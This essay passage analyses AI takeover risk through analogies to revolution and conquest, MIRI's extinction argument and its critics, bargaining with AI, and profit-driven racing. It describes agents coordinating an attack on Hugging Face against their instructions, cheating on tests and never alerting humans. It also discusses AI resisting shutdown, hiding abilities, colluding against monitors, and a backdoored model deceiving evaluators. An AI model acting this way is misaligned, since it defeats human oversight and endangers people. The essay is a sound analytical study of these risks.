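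Human revolutionaries are also tempted to let others take the risks. Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of this among the agents. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, because the results would help the others. Many of these agents had less to lose, since they were nearly out of computing budget or thought they had already failed. One abandoned an experiment it had proposed after judging the risk to its own score too high. OpenAI had also trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain some of the altruism.

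The agents built up an organisation within days, without any human leader. One agent with a large budget sent around a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others developed rules for holding or vetoing risky actions. But agents sometimes ignored these rules, overwrote each other's work or impersonated each other by mistake.

A few agents dissented. One called the attack malicious and refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real person for access to data. A revolution can fail because a conspirator informs the police, but no agent here alerted humans, although the investigators found between three and six cases where one considered it.

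Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal, who say they have no special expertise in AI, see "little evidence" that the agents acted of their own volition. They argue that training had rewarded undetected cheating, and that OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks, very large computing budgets and a poorly secured environment, with standard safeguards switched off. They add that every high-profile incident so far has involved systems under test, and that there's no clear evidence that released models with reasonable safeguards are dangerously misaligned.

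This explains where the behaviour came from but doesn't make it less dangerous. Christiano also blames training rewards. The writers accept that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous, so the disagreement is partly about whether "volition" is the right word for a learned tendency to cheat. Their point about testing conditions is stronger. The main model was a research system that OpenAI never meant to release, although about 5% of the agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use with its safeguards on.

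The incident therefore shows that agents can coordinate on a large scale, against their instructions, without resenting anyone. It is poor evidence that agents would try to overthrow a government. The agents rarely wrote about evading humans, as opposed to automated checks, and Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Nevertheless, one investigator, giving a personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

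### Soldiers, consent and the chance of reversal

The French and Russian monarchies fell when enough of their own soldiers stopped obeying. An AI takeover might not require any soldiers to change sides, if AI systems could disable or deceive the forces sent against them. The resemblance would be closer if states relied on AI for their security forces, because the AI's disobedience would then be the mutiny, as in Čapek's play. Human soldiers usually have families and friends among the protesters, and their officers can often see discontent growing. It's much less clear what would reveal that thousands of copies of a military AI were about to disobey.

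Revolutionaries also claim a right to rule. Even the Bolsheviks claimed to act for the workers and needed many people to believe it. AI systems that already controlled weapons and infrastructure wouldn't need anyone to believe such a claim. Before they gained that control, they might need a lot of human help, which they would have to get through persuasion, payment or threats. A covert takeover with no human supporters wouldn't meet Tilly's broad definition of a revolution, but a takeover could meet it if a significant part of the population came to accept an AI's claim to rule.

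Like a new revolutionary government, AI systems would at first depend on people's work, for instance to run power stations and make computer chips. This dependence would protect people only until machines could do the work. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover, or shortly afterwards if nobody could keep the environment habitable. In September he had said that "most people could die", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), but neither statement is a forecast of extinction.

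The attack on Hugging Face was reversible. Most of the agents stopped running at the same moment on 12 July, probably because some outside process shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* quotes Christiano's fear that the same kind of failure in much more capable systems might cause "irreversible harms". The Soviet state eventually fell in part because its leaders died and its subjects and officials lost faith in it. AI systems could copy themselves instead of ageing, and might not depend on anyone's faith. But different AI systems could turn against each other after a takeover, as revolutionaries often do, and that might give people another chance to regain control.

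### Conquest as a rival analogy

An AI takeover might resemble conquest more than revolution, because a conqueror doesn't need a grievance or the consent of the conquered. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, made the comparison in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. In the Indian Ocean, Afonso de Albuquerque took ports such as Goa and Malacca for Portugal with forces much smaller than the local populations.

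Kokotajlo argues that a small group can sometimes conquer large parts of the world even if it starts with few resources, knows little about the region and quarrels internally. The conquerors he cites had better weapons and ships, and perhaps more experience of this sort of war, but he thinks their advantage was modest. An AI might therefore be able to win without being overwhelmingly superior or controlling much of the economy.

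Local allies were essential in Mexico. Tens of thousands of indigenous soldiers fought beside fewer than a thousand Spaniards at the siege of the capital. Many came from Tlaxcala, a state that had been at war with the Aztecs for decades. In Peru, Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war between two brothers and exploited the hatred between their supporters. The Spaniards had no historic grievance against the Aztecs or the Incas, but they used the grievances of others. AI systems that recruited human allies could do the same, so a takeover might exploit political conflict even if the AI had no politics of its own. Conquest and revolution overlap in this respect, since divided elites make a regime vulnerable to both.

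The main objection is that the conquests depended heavily on disease. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital during the war and killed the new emperor, and an epidemic may have set off the Inca civil war by killing the previous ruler. After commenters including Matthew Barnett pressed this point, Kokotajlo added that the lesson may apply only in times of chaos and disruption. Disease can't explain Afonso's victories, because people around the Indian Ocean had long been exposed to the same illnesses as Europeans. But he mostly captured ports and forts, a much smaller feat than overthrowing a large inland state.

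The cases also have the same selection problem as Melson's study of genocide, since people remember the expeditions that worked. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of them survived. Kokotajlo needs only a few successes to show that such conquests are possible, but those successes are weak evidence of how probable one is. Another weakness of the analogy is that people design AI systems, test them in advance and own the buildings that house them. This gives people chances to prevent a takeover that the Aztecs and other conquered states did not have.

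### Could people bargain with AI systems?

Workers have often won higher wages or the vote without a revolution, because employers needed their labour and governments feared unrest. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose something similar for AI in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They assume that some human-level AI systems will be misaligned, and that humans and these systems will have reason to fear each other.

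They start from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that peace is worth 3 to each side and mutual attack is worth 1. If only one side attacks, it gets 5 and its victim gets 0. If an AI expects peace, attacking gets it 5 instead of 3, and if it expects an attack, attacking gets it 1 instead of 0, so it attacks either way. Humans reason the same way, so both sides end up with 1 when they could have had 3.

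Salib and Goldstein want to change the incentives to attack by giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. Humans and AIs could then start with small trades and continue as long as both kept their word, so that an attack would mean losing all future trade. They argue that a bare right not to be harmed, of the kind some animals have, would do little to change those incentives. The proposal could work even if the AI isn't conscious and doesn't feel exploited, as long as it has goals that trade can advance.

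The trouble is that a far stronger party may not need to keep the bargain. Suppose trade is worth $v$ a year to an AI, which values each year at a fraction $\delta$ of the one before. Suppose also that an attack would succeed with probability $p$ and be worth $W$, or nothing if it failed. The AI then does at least as well by keeping the peace if

$$\frac{v}{1-\delta} \ge pW$$

If $v = 1$, $\delta = 0.9$ and $W = 50$, peace is worth 10 to the AI, so it should keep the peace as long as its chance of winning, $p$, is at most 20%. If $p$ is 90%, an attack is worth 45. Greater capability would raise $p$, and it would lower $v$ once machines could do people's jobs more cheaply.

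Salib and Goldstein point out that someone who is better at every task can still gain from trade, because time spent on one task is time lost from another. By this principle, called comparative advantage, an AI could gain by trading with people, but it might gain more by taking their land and energy. Giving AI systems property rights could also make matters worse if they used their earnings to become more powerful. The proposal is therefore most promising for systems roughly as capable as humans, and much less so for superintelligence.

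The Hugging Face agents provide weak evidence on whether AI systems would keep promises. One agent had agreed to a test that was likely to ruin its own task. It tried to delay, then went ahead after another agent told it to honour the commitment. But the same agents broke OpenAI's rules throughout. It is also unclear what people could have offered them other than a higher score.

Tlaxcala is a more encouraging case. Although epidemics killed most Tlaxcalans, the Spanish crown granted Tlaxcala a degree of self-government and other privileges, and much of this lasted until the end of colonial rule. But Spain still needed Tlaxcala long after the conquest. In 1591, seventy years later, it was recruiting Tlaxcalan families to settle its dangerous northern frontier.

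## The argument that extinction is a technical problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that, unlike Spain after the conquest, a superintelligence would soon need nobody, including the company that built it. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads. They make the case to general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI's *The Problem* makes much the same case in a long essay. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

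1. People can build a superintelligence, and several companies are trying to.
2. Present methods do not let developers choose its goals.
3. It will pursue goals that do not include human survival, in ways that kill people or make the Earth uninhabitable.
4. It will be able to defeat anyone who tries to stop it.
5. So everyone dies, including its owners.

The book applies this only to a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding. MIRI expects that safer ways to build one exist in principle, but doesn't think anyone will find them soon. The title also doesn't express complete certainty. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. The friend shouldn't drink it just because a miracle might save them.

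### Can people build a superintelligence?

MIRI sees no reason for AI progress to stop at the level of the best humans. Within a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and engineers can increase an AI's computing power tenfold far more easily than evolution could enlarge the human brain. Like Christiano, MIRI expects AI systems to speed up AI research.

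Even some of the book's harshest critics accept this premise. In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, the journalist Timothy Lee expects AI to progress fast enough over the next decade that people should take superintelligence seriously now. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who once headed research at Yudkowsky's organisation, gives a date in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*. He doubts that larger language models alone will reach human-level AI, but he thinks some combination of methods could by about 2029.

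MIRI's evidence that superintelligence is possible is stronger than its evidence about how abruptly it would arrive. The speed matters because a slower arrival would give people time to study nearly superhuman systems before facing a superhuman one. One commenter on *The problem*, the version of MIRI's essay on the forum LessWrong, thought that three years of working on near-human systems would make a takeover look about a third as likely.

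### Why training may not install the intended goal

Engineers build a modern AI system by starting with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and running a program that repeatedly changes them so that the system's output scores better. They don't write a goal into the system. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that nobody can look at 500 billion numbers and understand what behaviour they encode. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore describe AI systems as "grown, not crafted".

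To see why a good score needn't mean a good goal, suppose a company trains an AI to repair software, and scores each repair by running some tests. One possible system, $A$, tries to make the software work. Another, $B$, tries to make the tests pass. If the tests are thorough and neither system can tamper with them, then

$$R(A,s) = R(B,s) \quad \text{for every training task } s$$

where $R$ is the score. The scores therefore give the training process no reason to prefer $A$. The company might get either one, depending on things like which is simpler for the process to find. The difference will appear only later, perhaps when the system gets a chance to edit the tests.

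MIRI uses "outer alignment" for the problem of choosing the right goal to train for, and "inner alignment" for the problem of getting any chosen goal into the system. It considers both unsolved and inner alignment more fundamental. Its main analogy is evolution, which selected humans for having surviving descendants. People instead ended up with a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until companies invented junk food.

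Kraus replies that no engineer was supervising evolution. AI developers can pause training, test the system and change what they reward, and they need products that customers will use. Selective breeding may be a closer analogy, since breeders have a purpose and have made many dogs gentle and obedient. Supporters of the extinction argument can answer that breeders start with an animal whose basic traits they know. But developers can show an AI billions of examples of the behaviour they want, far more than any breeder could.

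The larger dispute is about whether testing would reveal a bad goal. MIRI argues that a system's good behaviour when it has no chance of seizing power doesn't guarantee good behaviour when it has a real one. A capable system with the wrong goal could behave well until it was strong enough to seize power. Developers would then have to succeed on the first attempt, because a failure could kill the people who would need to learn from it.

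Kraus doesn't see why there should be a sharp divide between systems weak enough to study and systems strong enough to kill everyone. If capabilities grow gradually, developers could use each generation of AI to improve the safety of the next. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust, and that humans couldn't tell a correct solution from a wrong one. The second claim seems too strong, since checking an idea is often easier than coming up with it. But the worry is serious for any proposal that people can test only by building a superintelligence.

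The evidence from existing systems is mixed. MIRI cites a January 2024 Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained a model to follow secret instructions. The model hid the instructions during evaluations and reasoned clumsily about when to lie so that Anthropic would release it. The experiment shows that a bad goal can survive testing, but not how often one would arise by accident, because the researchers put this one there deliberately.

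*Alignment will happen by default*, a forum post, argues that models have kept getting better at following developers' intentions as developers have applied more reinforcement learning. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* is less optimistic overall, but it puts the risk that pre-training alone produces a coherent misaligned model at 1–5%, down from 5–10%. Pre-training is the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. This estimate excludes the risk from later training, in which developers reward systems for completing long tasks.

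The agents that attacked Hugging Face had been through such training and behaved rather like system $B$, so more reinforcement learning doesn't always make a system more obedient. But the incident only weakly supports MIRI's full premise, because a tendency to cheat on tests is very different from a settled goal that leaves out human survival.

### Why an AI with the wrong goal might kill people

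MIRI doesn't assume that an AI would hate anyone. It uses the chess program Stockfish as an example of goal-directed behaviour without emotion. Stockfish finds a way around whatever its opponent does and takes pieces because that helps it win. MIRI thinks a system that can complete long, difficult projects will need to be similarly persistent.

Staying switched on, keeping the same goal and acquiring resources would help an AI achieve almost any goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Todd notes in *Why AI won't do what we want by default* that this is true even of good goals, because an AI that makes scientific discoveries will make more of them if nobody turns it off. People who want to shut down or retrain an AI are therefore obstacles to almost any goal it might have.

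MIRI describes three ways a superintelligence could cause human deaths. It might take the land, energy and materials people need to live. It might also kill people because they could interfere with it, most obviously by building a second superintelligence with different goals. Or it might kill everyone as a side effect of industrial growth. If machines could build more machines exponentially, their waste and heat might make the planet uninhabitable within months. *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* (2023) adds that clean air, water or a stable climate might interfere with an AI's operations, and that war between several superintelligences could also make the Earth uninhabitable. Such side effects matter most for the claim of extinction, because they would kill people in remote places without the AI needing to find them.

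MIRI doesn't expect comparative advantage to save people either, because it didn't save horses. Once people had cars, they stopped relying on horses and turned many of the surplus ones into glue. After that, a horse's survival depended on whether anyone cared about it.

Goertzel thinks an AI probably would care about people. He agrees that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly be indifferent to humans, but he expects developers to start with some version of human values and give the system the purpose of serving at least some people. He also argues that intelligence and compassion tend to go together, since mammals are generally smarter and more caring than reptiles, and humans care about a wider range of creatures than other mammals do.

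The first point is a good reply to anyone who treats all goals as equally likely. Companies train their systems on human writing and select them for being helpful, which should make human-like values much more common than they would be by chance. The comparison with mammals is less convincing. Mammals care for their young and many live in groups, so their warmth may come from the way they live rather than from intelligence. Humans also have unusually broad compassion, yet they have driven many species to extinction by clearing land for other purposes.

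MIRI answers that a system can know what its developers consider good without caring about it, much as someone can pass an ethics exam without being ethical. It also compares possible goals to lottery tickets, most of which lose. That comparison assumes that developers have little influence over which goals a system ends up with, so it can't be used as evidence for that claim. The arguments on both sides therefore depend on how well training works, which was the subject of the previous premise.

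### Could it defeat everyone?

MIRI imagines a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work day and night at 10,000 times human speed. Each week would give it about two hundred years of thinking. MIRI expects such a system to beat a modern army because it would have better technology, just as a modern army would beat a medieval one. It also expects the system to hide its abilities until it could act decisively.

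Lee considers this the weakest part of the case. He points out a tension in the book, which first argues that some systems are too complicated for anyone to predict, then assumes that a superintelligence could master biology in about a week. Living things, wars and elections may all be too complex for even a very intelligent system to predict without slow, error-prone experiments.

A simple formula shows how much the experiments matter. Suppose thinking takes up a fraction $f$ of the time a research project needs, experiments take up the rest, and an AI thinks $s$ times faster than people. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

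$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If $f = 0.9$ and $s = 10{,}000$, the project goes only about ten times faster, so a week of work yields about ten weeks of progress, not two centuries. MIRI acknowledges this bottleneck but argues that a fast thinker would find ways to need fewer tests, as the designers of space probes do. If experiments took up only 1% of the time, the speed-up would be about a hundredfold. Nobody knows how far an AI could reduce the need for experiments, and it probably differs a lot between fields such as software and biology.

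Lee also argues that intelligence isn't the same as power. Chess players start with equal pieces, while a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. Physicists designed the atomic bomb, but Roosevelt and Truman stayed in charge of the war because the physicists needed a state to enrich the uranium. This comparison is less reassuring because AI systems, unlike the physicists, could copy themselves. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AI systems with roughly human abilities could win if they acted together, because they could come to outnumber people and have more resources.

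His most interesting suggestion is that people could ask other AI systems for help. Someone playing chess against a program has an even chance if they follow the advice of an identical program. Lee expects rival labs to catch up with the first superhuman AI within months, so a rogue system would have to outsmart humans who were advised by AI systems almost as capable as itself. Kraus adds that cheap language models could check the messages and outputs of more powerful systems for signs of a plot. He also suggests tighter security at AI companies and biology labs, which would have obstructed several steps in the book's story about Sable.

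Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if developers can't choose the goals of one AI, they can't rely on the others either, and the systems might collude against people. The Hugging Face attack partly supports this reply, since none of the agents alerted a human. But nearly all of them were copies of one model, and a monitor from a different developer might have behaved differently. Developers might also need only some of the monitors to be trustworthy, since one warning could expose a plot.

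People's responses would also change as AI improved. Kraus finds it implausible that, in the book's story, the developers do no real safety testing and nobody suspects an AI even after a pandemic begins. He expects visible disruption to cause alarm long before superintelligence arrives. Amodei's call for slower development suggests that this has happened to some extent. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that alarm may grow but doubt that humanity responds well to shocks.

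### Expert probabilities

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively soon. Most experts who have given a figure are less pessimistic, including several who take the danger very seriously. MIRI quotes two of them: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence until 2024.

| Person or group | Estimate | What it refers to | Reported by |
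|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research leaders | Above 90% | Extinction, without an aggressive policy response | MIRI |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 99.5% | The chance that one journalist would die because of AI | Kraus |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% | AI wiping out humanity within 20 years | MIRI |
| Geoffrey Hinton, April 2024 | Over 50% | "The existential threat", with no period given | MIRI |
| Jan Leike, August 2023 | 10–90% | Extinction-level catastrophe from superintelligence | MIRI |
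| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things going "really really badly" | Lee |

Averaging these numbers would be a mistake, because they refer to different events. Amodei's could include outcomes in which most people survive, and so could Christiano's estimates of an AI takeover. Nobody calculated any of them from past extinctions, and Hinton's two figures differ by a factor of at least five.

It's more informative to ask what someone must believe to reach a figure like MIRI's. Let $p_1$ to $p_4$ be the probabilities of the four premises, each assuming that the ones before it are true. The argument then implies a probability of

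$$P = p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4$$

Someone who gives each premise an 80% probability gets about 41% for the conclusion. To reach 90%, each premise would need about 97%. So a person could have only modest doubts about each premise and still end up far below 90%. This doesn't refute MIRI, because there could be other routes to extinction and because the premises aren't independent. An AI capable enough to fool its developers for years, for instance, is also more likely to defeat them. Kraus concludes that 90% confidence is premature, but also that even a small chance of extinction may be too high.

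### Why money would not buy survival

A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that rich people could not escape an AI catastrophe the way they can escape most other disasters. A billionaire in a bunker can wait for a pandemic to pass or for the dust from an asteroid to settle, but if machines had rebuilt the world for other purposes, there would be nowhere habitable to return to. The bunker would also depend on spare parts, power and specialists from an economy that no longer existed.

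A. Nobody then makes a stronger claim, that an AI would hunt down every last survivor because even one person poses some risk to it. A goal-directed system wouldn't necessarily do this. If survivors have a probability $q$ of causing a loss $L$, and it costs $c$ to find and kill them, the AI gains by doing so only if

$$qL > c$$

When the AI's control of the whole future is at stake, $L$ could be so large that even a tiny $q$ would give it enough reason to kill the survivors. But an AI might be so secure that $q$ was practically zero, or it might value human life slightly, which would give it a reason to spare them. The case against bunkers is therefore stronger if it relies on a ruined environment rather than on the AI hunting down every survivor.

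Wealth offers little protection against extinction, so rich and poor share an interest in avoiding it. Most of the political dangers that people worry about are different, because somebody expects to benefit from them. A chief executive who understood that a superintelligence would kill them and their family would have a selfish reason not to build it.

A few people might not share the interest in preventing human extinction, because they would welcome AI successors. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another page on the book's website, cites a New York Times report of a conversation between Elon Musk and Google's co-founder Larry Page. Page expected different kinds of intelligence to compete for resources and the best to win. Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity. Far more people would agree that extinction is terrible but disagree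 about how likely it is. They may also have unequal incentives to take the risk, even though they would all lose if it went wrong.

### Would a different owner be safer?

The second further conclusion is that changing the owner doesn't remove the danger. MIRI says the outcome would be the same whether a company, an army, a democracy or a dictatorship built the superintelligence. It compares the technology to a bomb that kills whoever builds it, along with everyone else, at an unpredictable time. In its words, "the ASI has you". (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

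This follows from the premises, because none of them is about the owner's intentions. If nobody can choose the system's goals, even a well-meaning owner can't give it good ones. Nationalising an AI company, or handing it to its workers, would change who gives the AI instructions but wouldn't make the AI follow those instructions.

But an owner can also decide how fast to go, how much testing to do and whether to build the system at all. A new owner who stopped the project would end the danger from it. So the conclusion applies only to owners who go ahead with similar methods and knowledge. It also no longer applies if developers learn to align a superintelligence, because then who controls it could matter a great deal.

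Goertzel disputes the conclusion more directly. He thinks an AI's design, ownership and early uses all shape what it comes to value. In his view, a system that thousands or millions of people help develop and govern would be less likely to acquire a narrow and destructive goal than one that serves a single company or army. He compares this to open-source software, which is often safer because many people can inspect it. He has a stake in the answer because he runs a decentralised AI platform. The comparison is also imperfect, because people can read software line by line but can't understand an AI's billions of weights just by having access to them.

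Goertzel's own project may not be a counterexample to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He says he is building a system, Hyperon, that differs greatly from current neural networks and is meant to reflect on its own values. A reader pointed out under his essay that the book's claim covers only methods like today's. If Hyperon were different enough, and its builders understood how to set its goals, Goertzel could be right about Hyperon even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about current AI.

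### A technical cause and a political remedy

Some people go further and argue that if a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, and an aligned one could let everyone prosper, then class, money and power seem almost irrelevant. The future would depend on whether somebody solved the engineering problem of aligning a superintelligence before somebody built one. The people rushing ahead would be confused rather than wicked, and the task would be to explain their mistake to them, not to defeat them.

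The conclusion that extinction is a technical problem doesn't follow from the premises, which describe what would happen if someone built a superintelligence, but not who might build it, why, or who could stop them. Even people with a shared interest can fail to act on it. MIRI itself describes the race between states as a coordination problem, and explaining the danger to one government won't solve that problem if the government expects the others to keep racing.

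MIRI therefore proposes an enforced international halt. According to the *Summary* (2026) of its draft agreement, the United States and China would begin by banning the development of superintelligence, and other countries would join later. The agreement would prohibit training runs of more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations. About thirty models had already exceeded ten times that amount by 2025. States would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth roughly $500,000, into monitored facilities. Sixteen such chips can perform about $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ operations a second, so even at full speed they would need two years to reach the limit.

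The agreement would also restrict research that makes AI more capable or training cheaper. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve, on site, any large training run the agreement permits. If a state or company tried to build a superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, carry out limited cyber or military attacks on its facilities.

Each of these provisions requires political decisions about who makes the rules and who has to obey them, and MIRI's drafts give different answers. An earlier draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has a council of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, which decides most matters by majority vote. In the later agreement, the council initially consists of only the United States and China, and each has a veto. Facts about neural networks can't settle which arrangement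 is fairer or more likely to last.

MIRI admits that governments currently lack the will to adopt such an agreement, and hopes that a crisis, a near miss or public pressure might change this. It reports that members of both houses of Congress have already asked for legislative proposals. MIRI also considers dangers other than misalignment, and its *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists misuse and war alongside extinction.

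In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) questions whether solving the technical problem would be enough. He argues that the fundamental danger is the power a superintelligence would give people, including easier access to dangerous technologies, whether or not it escapes control. He adds that much alignment work speeds up progress towards those capabilities. If he is right, engineers could solve alignment and still leave people able to destroy each other.

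If the argument's premises hold, nobody can win the race by building a superintelligence first. A state that built one before its enemies did would die with them, and so would its richest citizens. A government that believed this would have a strong reason to stop its own companies instead of hurrying. It would still have to persuade its rivals to stop, find a way to check that they had, and decide what to do if one of them refused.

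## The argument that profit and class power create the danger

Some critics on the left argue that rich people needn't be stupid to spend so much money trying to build a superintelligence, even if it would kill them along with everyone else. These critics say that the people who decide how fast to build AI expect to gain much more from it than most of the people who share the risk.

These critics disagree about what the danger is. The journalist Garrison Lovely takes extinction seriously, and argues in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) that competition for profit makes it more likely. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer, argues in *Extinction-level capitalism* that AI could ruin democracy by working as intended. James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that talk of a future catastrophe helps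 AI companies gain power now. A reader can accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

### Profit and the risk of extinction

Like MIRI, Lovely accepts that a very capable AI might come to see people as an obstacle and kill them. He adds that companies racing for market share have a reason to cut corners on safety, and that most of the people who would suffer never agreed to the risk. He also expects market pressure to make companies give AI systems more autonomy as the systems improve. One of his headings, "Capitalism Makes It Worse", fairly summarizes his view that profit increases a danger that might exist without it.

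His best-documented example is Google's response to Microsoft's Bing search engine, which used OpenAI's technology. Google declared a "code red" and rushed out its own chatbot, Bard, although employees had called it "a pathological liar". Lovely also quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who said he doesn't think intentions particularly matter under such intense competition. The episode shows that competition can lead a company to overrule its own staff's objections. But the likely harm was embarrassment, so it is weak evidence about whether Google would release a system that its managers thought might kill them.

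Competition might also make a dangerous system harder to shut down. In *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, a summary of the article, Lovely points out that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be the most valuable thing in existence. He thinks it might be easier to unplug the New York Stock Exchange than to turn off such an AI. On his account, the owners might resist a shutdown even before the AI itself resisted, which is what MIRI worries about.

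Lovely broadened the argument in his 2026 book *Obsolete*, which he describes in *"Sam Altman Would Hate It." My Book Obsolete is Available for Preorder*. He thinks AI companies are best understood as trying to build a machine that produces labour itself, and he calls the effort an "inequality engine". He also divides alignment into several problems. Engineers must get a machine to do what people want, and people must want the right things. The other problems are that unregulated companies will do only as much alignment as helps them compete, and that fear of foreign rivals drives countries to race.

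Lovely concludes that solving alignment wouldn't be enough to solve the problems that this project creates, because obedient machines could still put most people out of work. Solving it also wouldn't be necessary if people stopped the project, as he recommends. He is encouraged by the Nuclear Freeze movement, a mass campaign of the 1980s that he credits with changing Ronald Reagan's mind about arms control. Like Lovely, MIRI wants to stop the development of machines that could replace or overpower people, but it puts much less weight on capitalism.

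But people's views on AI don't divide neatly by class. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review of the book, repeats Lovely's observation that Elon Musk has sided with the Service Employees International Union against Nancy Pelosi and the billionaire investor Marc Andreessen. This is less of a problem for Lovely's argument, which is mostly about what competition makes companies do, than for a theory in which all capitalists share one view of AI.

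### Unequal incentives

Even when a danger threatens everyone equally, some people can have more reason than others to risk it. Suppose, for illustration, that everyone values survival at 100 and that a project has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Each person's expected loss is therefore 10. An owner who expects to gain 15 from the project would go ahead, while a worker who expects to gain 3 would refuse.

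More generally, if $p$ is the probability of death, $V$ is the value a person puts on survival and $g$ is their expected gain, a self-interested person favours the project when

$$g > pV$$

With these numbers, the worker would accept a risk of up to 3% and the owner a risk of up to 15%. They would disagree about the project only if the risk fell between those figures. At 1% both would want it, and at 20% neither would.

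The incentive argument is therefore strongest for moderate risks. MIRI's research leaders put the risk at 90%, which would make the expected loss 90, and an owner would need an enormous gain to go ahead. Someone who agrees with MIRI about the risk can't easily explain the behaviour of AI companies by greed alone. The companies' leaders probably think the risk is much lower, or expect somebody else to build the system if they don't.

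The example also shows how a project can be bad for people as a group but good for the person who decides. With one owner and 1,000 workers, the total expected gain is 3,015 and the total expected cost is 10,010. The owner goes ahead because their own expected gain is 15 and their own expected cost is only 10. If they had to pay each worker 7 to cover the worker's net loss, they would owe 7,000 and the project would no longer be worthwhile for them. Economists use the term "externality" for a cost that someone imposes on others without paying for it.

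The philosopher Émile Torres objects to the lack of consent rather than the size of the harm. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (September 2026), Torres accused AI companies of unilaterally deploying extremely dangerous technology while professing respect for democracy. This objection could hold even if the gamble were a good one. If the worker expected to gain 12 instead of 3, the project would be in their interest, but someone else would still have decided to expose them to a 10% chance of death.

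Torres's charge supports Lovely's complaint about who makes the decision. It gives less support to the idea that profit is the main problem, because a government or charity that imposed the same risk without asking would face the same objection. It's also hard to say what would count as consent. Nobody can ask eight billion people individually, and a vote in the United States wouldn't show that people in India or Nigeria consent.

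### Rivals and Coxon's resignation

So far the example assumes that the danger disappears if the owner stops. With several companies in the race, it might not. Suppose other companies' projects already create a 9% chance that everyone dies, and one more project would raise it to 10%. Then joining the race adds an expected cost of only 1 to each person. Even someone who expected to gain 3 would join, so a company owned by its workers might race as well. If $p_0$ is the risk without the extra project and $p_1$ is the risk with it, the condition becomes

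$$g > (p_1 - p_0)V$$

Jacob Coxon described a similar problem when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked for three years on pre-training at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought their safety work was inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, though he didn't call it fake. He said researchers could see the hazards but kept going because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He added that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

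Fortune (2026) quotes Coxon's claim that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right that they believe this. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence. But he thought the company was trying its best, and he stayed. Both men took the danger seriously, so their opposite choices look more like a disagreement about whether leaving would help than a difference in greed.

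Coxon also gave up money. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before his equity would have vested, and that he said he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing. The evidence for the argument about incentives is mixed. Equity gives employees a financial reason to stay and to want their company to grow, but it didn't keep Coxon from leaving. We can't infer from one resignation how many other employees stay for the money.

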